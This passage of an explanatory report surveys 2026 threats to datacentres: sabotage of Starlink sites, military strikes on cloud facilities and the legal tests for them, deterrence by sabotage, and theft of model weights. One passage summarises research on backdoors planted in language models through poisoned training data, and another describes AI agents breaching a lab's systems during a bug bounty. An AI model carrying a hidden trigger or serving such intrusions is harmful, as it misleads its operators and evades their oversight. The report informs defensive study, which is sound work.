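Prosecutors did not have to prove that the three men at the warehouse knew anything about Russia, because setting fire to a building and endangering lives is a serious crime whoever pays for it. They had to prove a link to a foreign power only for Earl and Reeves, and they found it in Earl's messages. An organiser who deleted his chats, or who dealt with a gang member instead of an account tied to Wagner, would have been much harder to convict of working for a foreign state. Nobody on the Russian side of Earl's chats has stood trial.

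### The fires at Starlink sites

In autumn 2026 arsonists attacked three sites used by Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Starlink's satellites relay users' traffic to ground stations, which are groups of antennas wired to the internet. Ukraine's armed forces depend heavily on Starlink, and ground stations in other European countries carry some of their communications.

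The first attack was on 23 September at Wola Krobowska, a village about 40 kilometres south of Warsaw. Cameras recorded two men climbing the station's fence and setting fire to an electrical cabinet. The fire caused no major disruption to the internet, according to *Germany detains two suspects in arson attack on Starlink station near Warsaw* (2026), a report by The Insider, an investigative outlet run by Russian journalists in exile.

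The next day, according to h.ua's *Польща* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest, residents noticed two strangers about ten kilometres from the station. A local officer stopped the two, who were Turkish citizens, but police let them go despite doubts about their documents. They took a taxi to Warsaw in wet, dirty clothes. The driver recorded their conversation, and a translator later picked out the words "operation", "base" and "satellite". By then the two men had gone on to Germany, where police arrested them on 12 October. German police also held a Turkish woman suspected of driving them to Poland.

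Three weeks later German police arrested another Turkish citizen, whom they suspect of giving the two men their instructions. Officers seized eight mobile phones and some ammunition, according to The Insider's *German police arrest Turkish man suspected of organizing arson attack* (2026).

The second fire, on the night of 9 October, did the most damage. It destroyed three antennas and affected five others at the Plana satellite station near Sofia, Bulgaria. Prosecutors accuse two 19-year-old German citizens, one also a citizen of Turkey and the other of Serbia. According to ABC News' *Bulgarian authorities seek arrests Germans in arson of Starlink antennas* (2026), the pair allegedly drove in from Serbia, set the fire and left by the same border crossing a few hours later. Their car had German plates but belonged to neither of them, according to Kommersant's *БНТ* (2026), which cites Bulgarian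 television. Serbia is outside the European Union, so border officers check passports at the crossing, which probably made the two men easier to identify.

On 18 October, at about two in the morning, someone started a fire on the grounds of a datacentre run by Delska in Vilnius, Lithuania. SpaceX rents premises there for equipment that serves nine Starlink antennas. The authorities had warned the company a day or two earlier, according to Vilmantas Vitkauskas, head of Lithuania's National Crisis Management Centre, in Daily Baltic's *Arson attempt targets SpaceX premises housing Starlink equipment* (2026). The prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, said the site's security had been increased. A guard put the fire out before firefighters arrived, and it did not damage the equipment or disrupt the service.

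The warning may have come from intelligence about a particular plan, or it may have been common sense, since two Starlink stations had burned in the previous four weeks. Either way, it gave the guard a reason to be alert. Vitkauskas thought a successful fire would probably have caused some disruption, but said in Daily Baltic's *Police investigate attempted arson of Starlink equipment in Vilnius* (2026) that Starlink had other stations available.

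The arsonists in Vilnius targeted satellite equipment, and no official has suggested that they cared about AI or the datacentre itself. They would presumably have attacked the antennas wherever SpaceX had put them. The case matters for AI infrastructure because hired saboteurs reached the grounds of a working datacentre and started a fire there. Delska's site was attacked because it rented space to SpaceX, and its other customers were exposed to the same fire. Any operator of a shared site risks an attack aimed at one of its tenants, and the risk is higher than usual with a tenant that supplies an army at war.

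### Who blames Russia, and on what evidence

Poland has been the most definite in blaming Russia. When it announced the arrests on 12 October, Siemoniak said there was "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was behind the fire, and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the fire another act of hybrid warfare, meaning hostile action that combines methods such as sabotage, cyber attacks and propaganda. h.ua's *Польща затримала підозрюваних у підпалі станції Starlink* (2026) reports a narrower allegation from Polish prosecutors, who say the two men acted on the instructions of an unidentified person, in the interests of Russian intelligence. If the prosecutors cannot identify that person, they will have trouble showing who that person worked for.

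Lithuanian police have been more cautious than politicians about blaming Russia. Within hours of the Vilnius fire, Vitkauskas said the three attacks appeared to be a Russian attempt to disrupt Starlink and hamper Ukrainian operations. The suspects were still at large, so he can only have been relying on the pattern of attacks or on intelligence. Eleven days later, after the arrests, police said only that they were investigating possible links to Russia. According to The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries* (2026), they had not yet established the ultimate motive.

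The strongest public evidence concerns who lit the fires, at least in Poland and Bulgaria, where investigators have footage. Lithuanian police say that the two men accused of the Bulgarian fire carried out the attempt in Vilnius and were connected to the suspects in Poland, but they have not publicly explained the connection. If the connection is proved in court, it will show that somebody organised a campaign against Starlink, but it may not show who.

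The most specific lead pointing to Russia involves the Daltons, a Turkish gang that engages in extortion, arms trafficking and contract killing. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the two men arrested in October probably belonged to the gang or acted for its supporters. Russia detained the gang's suspected leader, Beratcan Gökdemir, in 2024 but never handed him over to Turkey, which had asked for his extradition. German intelligence officials say Russia released him and put him under its protection. Some experts have speculated that the Kremlin wanted something from the gang in return, according to Meduza's *Russian intelligence may have hired a Turkish crime gang* (2026).

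This gives Russia a way to reach the gang and a favour to call in, but it doesn't show that Gökdemir passed on an order to burn anything. The Daltons commit crimes for money, so another client could in principle have hired them, but it is hard to think of one. The suspects in Vilnius had no known ties to Lithuania, and nobody makes money from burning an antenna. The Russian army would benefit directly if Ukrainian units lost their connection. Russian direction is by far the most likely explanation of the three fires, but it is an inference from motive and opportunity. A criminal court would want evidence of an instruction, such as a message or a payment. Reports of the Starlink fires have not yet described a payment or the contents of the eight phones.

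Intelligence agencies may well have better evidence than they have published. A minister could accuse Russia on the basis of an intercepted call, but prosecutors could not use it at trial without showing Russia which of its calls are being overheard. This is one reason why governments often sound more certain than prosecutors. Governments can also be wrong, and Polish and Lithuanian leaders have political reasons to blame Russia quickly.

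If the Daltons were involved, Russia has changed its method. *Der Spiegel* reported that Russia's services had until then relied mainly on petty criminals who took jobs for small sums. A gang has its own recruiters and drivers, and it puts more people between the intelligence officer and the fire. But a gang is easier for police to investigate than a stranger on Telegram, because detectives in several countries may already have files on its members and one arrest can lead to many others.

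Turkish police raided the gang on 27 October and detained 85 people, 35 of them minors, across 30 provinces. The Insider's *Turkey detains 85 gang members linked to Russian-ordered Starlink arson in Poland* (2026) says that the gang recruited members through social media and sent them instructions in WhatsApp groups. Russia's role is not settled, although the headline presents it as fact. The reports also do not accuse all 85 of taking part in the Polish fire. Bianet's *Dozens detained in raids across Turkey* (2026) describes an investigation into the whole gang, which is allegedly linked to the people arrested over the sabotage.

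### Police work across borders

The suspects lived in Germany, and the three fires were in Poland, Bulgaria and Lithuania. Police cannot arrest people in another country, so each investigation depended on the German authorities. Within the European Union, the main tool is the European arrest warrant. A court in one member state issues it, police in another make the arrest, and a court there decides whether to hand the suspect over. Ministers have no say, which makes the process much quicker than ordinary extradition.

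EU rules normally give the court 60 days from the arrest to decide a contested case. German police arrested the two Turkish men on 12 October, and by 8 December a German court had agreed to hand them to Poland, where they could face life imprisonment. This was fast by the standards of international law, but arsonists can move between countries more quickly. The suspects in the Bulgarian case left Bulgaria within hours. On 19 October, news came that a court in Sofia had approved warrants for them, the day after the fire in Vilnius that they are also accused of setting. German police arrested them in Duisburg on 23 October.

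More than one country may also seek to try the same suspects. Bulgaria has asked Germany to hand over the two 19-year-olds, and their lawyers intend to fight the warrant, according to *Germany holds two 19-year-olds over Bulgaria's Starlink arson* (Zoria, 2026). Lithuania has named them as suspects in a terrorism case but had not decided by the end of October whether to request them too. If it does, a German court will have to choose which country gets them first, and the other may wait years for its trial.

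Britain would be in a weaker position because it left the European arrest warrant system when it left the EU. Under the agreement that replaced it, Germany does not surrender its own citizens to Britain. If two Germans set fire to a London datacentre and returned home, British police would have to send the evidence to Germany and hope that prosecutors there took the case.

None of these arrangements reaches an organiser in Russia. The Russian constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and Gökdemir's case suggests that other people can find shelter there if they are useful. Governments can respond only by other means, such as sanctions and expulsions. Poland and Britain summoned Russian diplomats after a drone attack at Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026, which Germany blamed on Russia. Russia denied involvement and said it would close the Goethe-Institut's German cultural centres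 in reply to similar German measures.

Siemoniak has compared the problem to a monster that grows a new head whenever someone cuts one off. Convictions can end the case against an ordinary gang, but a state can go back online and hire somebody else for a small sum. An organiser is harder to replace than an arsonist, because the state has to find another person it trusts to recruit and instruct people. The November arrest in Germany may therefore do Russia more harm than the arrests of the men accused of lighting the fires, particularly if investigators can use the phones to identify who was giving the organiser his orders.

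## Military strikes on datacentres

Armies at war often claim responsibility for their attacks, whereas a state that hires an arsonist usually wants to deny involvement. In 2026 Iran and Russia each struck commercial datacentres from the air and publicly explained why. Drones also hit datacentres belonging to Yandex, Russia's biggest internet company.

Datacentres had been military targets before the strikes in the Gulf. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed some of its first cruise missiles at Ukrainian government datacentres, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), an article by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity. The Gulf strikes were new because the buildings belonged to a cloud company, which rents computers to many customers at once.

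### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Iran attacked Gulf states that host American bases in retaliation for a joint American and Israeli military campaign against it. Two of those states, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, also host datacentres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

At about 4.30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026, objects struck one of Amazon's datacentres in the UAE, causing sparks and a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for their permission to turn it back on. This account comes from Amazon's status updates, copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), but *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, puts the strikes before sunrise.

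The next morning a second group of Amazon's datacentres in the UAE lost power. Amazon began investigating that fault three minutes after it began investigating one in Bahrain, according to the times in IsDown and in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The timing suggests a single wave of attacks, although a site can lose power some time after a strike. Amazon at first called both faults a "localized power issue". It did not name drones as the cause until the early hours of 3 March, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

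Press accounts differ on whether Iran hit the Bahrain site directly. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that drones or missiles struck all three datacentres. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" the two in the UAE, and that a drone landed close enough to the one in Bahrain to damage its equipment. Amazon's account is the best evidence for those first days because its staff were assessing the damage.

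The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some places water used to fight the fires did further damage. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. The affected services in the UAE included SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models. The web page customers use to control their rented machines also malfunctioned, so some customers lost the tools they needed to move their work elsewhere. The disruption stayed local, unlike the worldwide outages caused by earlier software faults at Amazon (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

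On 2 March Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day. But *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the loss of a second group of datacentres in Bahrain in April took all of Amazon's services there offline. An internal memo described some sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates as "hard down" and gave no date for a return to normal, according to *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* (Tom's Hardware).

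In July Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Amazon datacentre in Bahrain. They called this a response to American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction in Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Amazon's services in Bahrain had already gone offline in April, so the lack of service there could not show whether the claim was true.

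On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, or only in the part of its UAE operation that had caught fire on 1 March. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that most customers had by then moved to datacentres in other countries, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, and it has promised customers in Bahrain another update in early 2027.

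### Why the system survived one loss but not two

Amazon groups its datacentres into regions, such as the UAE, and divides each region into at least three "availability zones". Each zone consists of one or more datacentres and is physically separate from the others. A region's zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other, so data can pass between them with very little delay. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work.

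Amazon had designed its main storage service to survive the total loss of one zone, and the service kept working normally after the first fire, on 1 March. When a second zone failed the next morning, customers began to get errors when saving and retrieving data.

Keeping a full copy of everything in all three zones would be expensive, so engineers of large storage systems often split the data and add a check piece. Suppose a file consists of the numbers 5 and 8. The system stores 5 in the first zone, 8 in the second and their sum, 13, in the third. This takes up one and a half times the space of the original file, compared with three times for full copies. If the first zone burns, subtracting 8 from 13 recovers the 5. If the second burns too, only the 13 is left, and the original could just as well have been 6 and 7. Amazon's real method is more complicated, but its stated limit was also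 the loss of one zone.

A bank can't have two zones recording different balances for the same account, so many databases accept a change only when most of their zones confirm it. A database with three such zones can keep working after losing one, but not after losing two. The surviving zone has no way to detect whether the others have burned down or have only lost their connection and are still taking payments, so the safe option is for it to stop.

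The surviving zones also need enough computers to take on the extra work. If three zones share the work equally, losing one leaves each of the others with 1.5 times its normal work, and losing two leaves the last with three times its normal work. Few companies would pay to keep that much equipment idle. After the second failure, customers could not start new machines in the UAE region, although those already running in the third zone were largely unaffected.

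All these designs rely on failures being mostly independent. If each of two zones had a 1% chance of being down on any given day, both would be down on only one day in 10,000. That calculation is reasonable for burst pipes and faulty generators. But an army chooses its targets, and an attack on one zone makes an attack on the other far more likely.

Copies in another region would have survived, which is why Amazon urged customers to move to Europe, Asia or the United States. But a second region costs more, and the greater distance slows some services. National law may also require a bank or ministry to keep its data in the country. RUSI argues that the strikes weaken the case for such rules. Ukraine kept its digital public services running during Russian bombardment with help from cloud services abroad, and Estonia keeps copies of state records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. Data held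 abroad is still at some risk if an enemy is attacking one company's datacentres wherever it can reach them.

### What Iran said it was doing

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Fars, an Iranian news agency, said the Guards had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in enemy military and intelligence work.

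The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks. But there is no public evidence that it used these buildings, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether it did. RUSI suggests Iran had other motives, since the strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest and hurt American technology companies, whose shares drive the US stock market. They also made ordinary people feel the war when their payments failed. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the sites in the UAE, because its drones had been fairly accurate and a datacentre is a large target.

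Datacentres on both sides were hit. On 11 March a strike, presumably American or Israeli, hit a datacentre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. The datacentre stored pay records for the Revolutionary Guards and the army, and some soldiers were paid late. The same day, an Iranian outlet close to the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, all belonging to American companies. Both events appear in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

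### Kyiv and Vladimir

In September 2026 Russia attacked several datacentres in Kyiv within a week. An attack on Wednesday 23 September damaged equipment at two internet providers, and about 100,000 households in and around the city then had trouble getting online. Ukraine's foreign minister said the strikes had also disrupted access to air raid warnings on mobile phones. That Friday a drone hit a business centre containing a datacentre of the telecoms company Datagroup, killing four people and injuring seven. Rescuers found three of the dead in a car park outside, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

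Russia's defence ministry said the Datagroup site processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. It also claimed attacks on four other operators that week. Ukrainian officials saw no sign of damage to military or state communications. Datagroup switched to backup sites and reported no loss of customer data. Amazon's customers in Bahrain fared much worse, but Datagroup's sites took fewer hits, so this doesn't prove that its backups were better designed.

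DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* counted an attack on a datacentre in Vladimir, east of Moscow, as the third such strike on the company. Drones are unlikely to have hit one company's datacentres three times by accident. According to CEOBS, such attacks have disrupted the economy and daily life in Russia and led to proposals for protecting datacentres there.

### The effect on investment in the Gulf

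Gulf governments have offered AI companies cheap land and energy, hoping to depend less on oil and gas. President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, including Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Iran has since threatened the campus. An enemy can benefit from threatening such a site without attacking it, because datacentres "can be held hostage", according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026).

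The strikes have probably made building datacentres in the Gulf more expensive without removing the reasons to do it. Energy there is still cheap, and governments still have money to invest. Amazon is rebuilding in the UAE. But a company that opens a datacentre in the region now has to consider war insurance and keeping copies of its data on another continent. Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, suggested that datacentres there might need missile defence.

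Harding proposes that the US government share more intelligence with technology companies and consider acting as a backup insurer if private policies don't cover acts of war. She also wants it to announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. That might deter a country at peace with America, but it would probably have done little in March, when Iran was already at war with the United States and had less to fear from a threat of retaliation.

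Missile defence would also create a legal problem. An air defence battery is itself a military target, so putting one next to a datacentre gives an enemy a lawful reason to fire near it.

### When a datacentre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, armed forces may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian property. The usual definition of a military objective comes from the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The treaty binds Russia and Ukraine. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified it, but lawyers generally regard its core rules as binding on every state by custom.

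An army's own datacentre will normally meet this definition. A commercial one with only civilian customers will not, but it can become a military objective if an army starts to use it, for instance to run software that selects targets. The attacker needs good reason to believe this about the particular building, so Amazon's contracts with the American military don't make every Amazon datacentre a lawful target.

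Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. RUSI says that the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm. The treaty is somewhat more permissive. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take practical precautions, such as checking what the target is and choosing a method that endangers fewer civilians.

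Suppose an army's targeting software runs on 20 of a datacentre's 1,000 racks, and the others serve banks, shops and a hospital. Even this small military use can make the building a lawful target. An attacking commander then has to weigh the benefit of disabling the software against the likely deaths in and around the building, the damage to the other 980 racks, and probably the effect on the hospital's patients. Lawyers disagree about how many such indirect effects to count, and about whether losing data counts as damage to civilian property or only damage to the machines does.

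In practice, the commander may not know about the 20 racks. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's software runs. They can also move that software between buildings, and sometimes between countries, so correct information about a building may be out of date within days.

A strike on a shared datacentre is also harder to justify when the military customer has good backups. An army that pays for copies in several regions might lose its software for only a few minutes, which is hardly a definite military advantage for the attacker, while a small clinic that paid for a single zone could lose its records permanently.

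Iran's case looks weak on these tests. If the Guards attacked a datacentre to find out whether it had a military role, they can't have known beforehand that it had one. Russia made a more specific claim about Datagroup, and if the site did process military intelligence, it may have been a lawful target. Russia would still have needed to consider the people in the business centre and the car park outside. The lack of damage to military communications doesn't settle whether the strike was lawful, because the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably expect beforehand. The Tehran strike raises the question of whether a system for paying soldiers is a military target. Such a system contributes to the fighting only indirectly, and most governments define military targets more narrowly than the United States does.

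The law also requires defenders to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as is feasible. An army could do this by running its software in separate military datacentres, which would give enemies less excuse for hitting commercial ones. The United States instead has a $9 billion military cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, presumably because they offer more computing power and better software than the Pentagon could build for itself.

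Prosecutions are possible but slow. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military figures over strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid. Prosecutors could bring a similar case over strikes on datacentres, but Iran, Bahrain and the UAE are not members of the court.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Datacentres were among many targets in the wars of 2026. Some strategists expect that states will also attack them to stop a rival from building a dangerously powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace.

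Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A country that races to build it could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate its rivals. Those rivals also have the means to stop the project before it finishes, because a large datacentre is very hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave it open to hackers and insiders. A government that understands this should expect to lose its project, and so should not begin the race. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other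 would do the same.

They expect a state to begin quietly and escalate only if it has to:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil the training so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on a datacentre or the power plants that supply it.
4. Physical attacks on those sites, including with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary.
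5. Wider hostilities, such as threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They don't expect the arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want states to tell each other what these steps are, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to reckless governments and extremists, who may not respond to threats. Large datacentres should be far from cities, and inspectors should check which ones are training dangerous new models, so that states can leave alone those that only answer customers' questions. The standoff is meant to give states time to reach agreements on verification, not to last for decades.

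Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while one that starts an AI race risks losing an expensive project. Suppose a government would lose C if its rivals wrecked the project and gain V if it won the race, and its chance of being stopped is q. It will hold back only if qC is greater than (1 − q)V. If winning seems nine times as valuable as the project, the threat works only when the chance of being stopped is above 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that sabotage doesn't have to deter anyone if it reliably stops the project, but their argument would then depend on how reliable sabotage is.

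A saboteur also has to act before the company finishes the model and copies it elsewhere, because bombing the datacentre after that will achieve little. Satellites that can detect a huge building can't detect a better training method, and the dangerous step might come from research that uses no more chips than usual. A nervous government may therefore want to attack early, on poor evidence. Inspections would help, but they require rivals either to let each other into their most secret projects or to trust AI inspectors, a technology that Hendrycks and colleagues admit is speculative.

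Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames a software fault, but a government that doesn't know it has been attacked won't be deterred by the attack from racing to build AI. This is presumably why Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, even if the acts themselves stay secret.

The most serious objection is that a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state's territory could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that they prefer cyberattacks to missile strikes, and datacentres built far from cities. Companies are already choosing rural sites because energy is cheaper there. In the United States, 67% of planned new facilities are in rural areas, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Distance from a city would save lives in a strike, but a government could still regard the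 strike as an act of war.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest that states may also attack simply to stay ahead of a rival. In their model, each country builds up its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while trying to degrade its rival's, and ordinary AI capacity is a target as well as any superintelligence project. The model is a diagram of causes and effects that they have not yet tested with numbers. If it is roughly right, there may be no clear line between the datacentres that Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare and the ones they expect states to threaten.

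The strikes of 2026 support the claim that datacentres are hard to defend, since Iran disabled several with drones. They offer less support for the rest of the theory. Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence project, and it hit sites that served ordinary customers. It also went straight to physical attack because it was already at war. No government has publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's AI training, which could mean that none has tried or that one has done so without being discovered.

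### What is left to police and fire services

Air defence is the armed forces' job. Police and firefighters can't stop a missile, and the powers some police have against small drones are of little use against military ones. Civil services still have to warn and rescue people, put out fires and make the site safe. The Gulf and Kyiv strikes show some of what this involves.

At Amazon's datacentre in the UAE, firefighters cut the power because using water near live equipment can be deadly, and they decided when it could be restored. The cut also disabled the backup generators. Before any attack, a datacentre's managers and the local fire service could establish which parts of the building crews can isolate separately, where the diesel and batteries are, and who has the authority to restore power. Every operator should do this regardless of the risk of attack, because they would need the same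 plan in an accidental fire.

A burning datacentre may also endanger people nearby. CEOBS points out that many datacentres are in populated areas and that little is known about the pollution an attack would cause. Fire crews may have to tell residents to stay indoors, or evacuate them, without knowing exactly what is in the smoke. They also have to consider the risk of a second strike on the same place, since such strikes have killed rescuers in Ukraine. Police can help by keeping onlookers away and holding back crews that the site doesn't yet need, while bomb disposal teams check for unexploded weapons.

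A strike on a datacentre may disable some of the emergency services' tools. People in Kyiv had trouble getting air raid warnings on their phones, so a city needs sirens or loudspeakers that work without the internet. A police force that keeps its dispatch system in the cloud needs another way to send out officers when the cloud fails. RUSI found that most governments don't know in detail which essential services depend on which datacentres, so a police force may not learn that its control room relies on a particular datacentre until after an attack.

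Police may not know at first whether a drone that hit a datacentre belonged to a foreign military, a hired saboteur or a lone extremist. Outside a declared war, they would have to treat the site as a crime scene until they knew. This is sensible even when the attacker is obvious, because a war crimes prosecutor may need the evidence years later, and firefighters and repair crews can easily destroy it on the first day. Drone fragments, camera footage and records of who was in the building can help to show which weapon hit it and whether the datacentre had a military use.

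## Hacking, theft and insiders

A hacker can break into a datacentre's computers without anyone noticing, which is not true of a missile strike, and may want to stay there for months. Once inside an AI system, the hacker can stop the service, copy the model weights, or tamper with the model so that it misbehaves.

### Stopping, copying and tampering

Hackers usually stop a service by flooding it with more requests than it can answer, or by encrypting its files and demanding a ransom for the key. Users see error messages within minutes, so the company knows something is wrong, but it may need hours to tell an attack from a software fault.

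Hackers may break into a system long before they disrupt it. In June 2026, Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence team told a congressional hearing that Chinese hackers had embedded themselves in American critical infrastructure so that they could disrupt it later (House Committee on Homeland Security, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership*, 2026).

Copying model weights interrupts nothing, so the main sign of the theft is data leaving the network. This is easy to miss at a site that sends out huge amounts of data all day. Companies can make the theft easier to spot by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed it takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

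Companies can be slow to discover thefts by their own staff. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, most of the copying took place between May 2022 and May 2023, and Google did not start to uncover it until December 2023. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

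A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in. In a method called distillation, it asks the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the June hearing that foreign models used to gain similar abilities 12 to 18 months after American ones, and that the gap had shrunk to four to six months. He thought distillation was partly responsible. The imitator gets an approximation of the model rather than its weights, and its queries look to the victim like those of ordinary customers.

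Tampering can be even harder to detect. Someone who can slip documents into a model's training data may be able to give the model a "backdoor", a hidden reaction to a particular phrase. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by planting documents in the training data of several models. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, and the number hardly changed between models with 600 million weights and models with 13 billion. Gibberish does little harm, and a more dangerous backdoor, such as one that makes a model write insecure software, might take more documents.

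Changes to a finished model are easier to catch. Staff can run the file of weights through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if even one weight is altered. If they recorded the hash when training ended, they can calculate it again later and compare the two. This doesn't help when the tampering took place during training, because there is no correct version to compare against. Testers can ask the model thousands of questions, but they are unlikely to include the secret phrase by chance.

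### How well companies protect model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American think tank, proposed five levels of security, each defined by the most capable attacker it would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking agencies |
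| 5 | The top agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would take years of work and help from governments. A level describes a whole system, so a company with excellent encryption can still be at level 1 if a cleaner can take a drive out of the building.

Companies publish too little for outsiders to place them confidently on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced safeguards meant to stop criminal gangs and most other attackers without state backing, but said they did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. That is close to level 3. Other leading companies have given no public reason to think they are far ahead, so a state agency would probably have a good chance of stealing a model's weights if it made them a top priority.

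The levels also become harder to meet as attackers improve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much harm hackers could do with and without AI in nine scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Most of the estimates came from AI models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Their general finding is more believable. The AI systems they tested are now well out of date, so a company that met level 3 in 2025 may have to do considerably more to meet it now.

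### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the American government, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Its researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral.

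The agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic and other companies buy from suppliers. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report. It says the researchers accessed meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and staff conversations about advanced AI models.

Anthropic confirmed that the attackers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic records of user accounts. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. The attackers had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same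 day. It told federal officials and stopped using the supplier's software until the supplier confirmed it was fixed.

Cathedral called the episode a wake-up call, saying that weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger the most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk to national security, broken some of the scheme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

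Both have a commercial interest in their version. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's invitation and thought the problem was real. He said many companies struggle to control outside software connected to their systems, but Anthropic could have done better. His view seems fair to both sides. The weights stayed out of reach, which matters most. But a foreign intelligence service would learn a lot from salaries and staff conversations, including who works on the newest models and who might be open to a bribe.

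The rules of a bug bounty give researchers permission to do what would otherwise be a computer misuse offence, so a dispute over whether a researcher followed them can lead to a criminal allegation that police could investigate.

### The scale of AI-assisted attacks

Criminals also have AI agents. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using cheap AI models to run software designed for testing a company's defences. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the tool.

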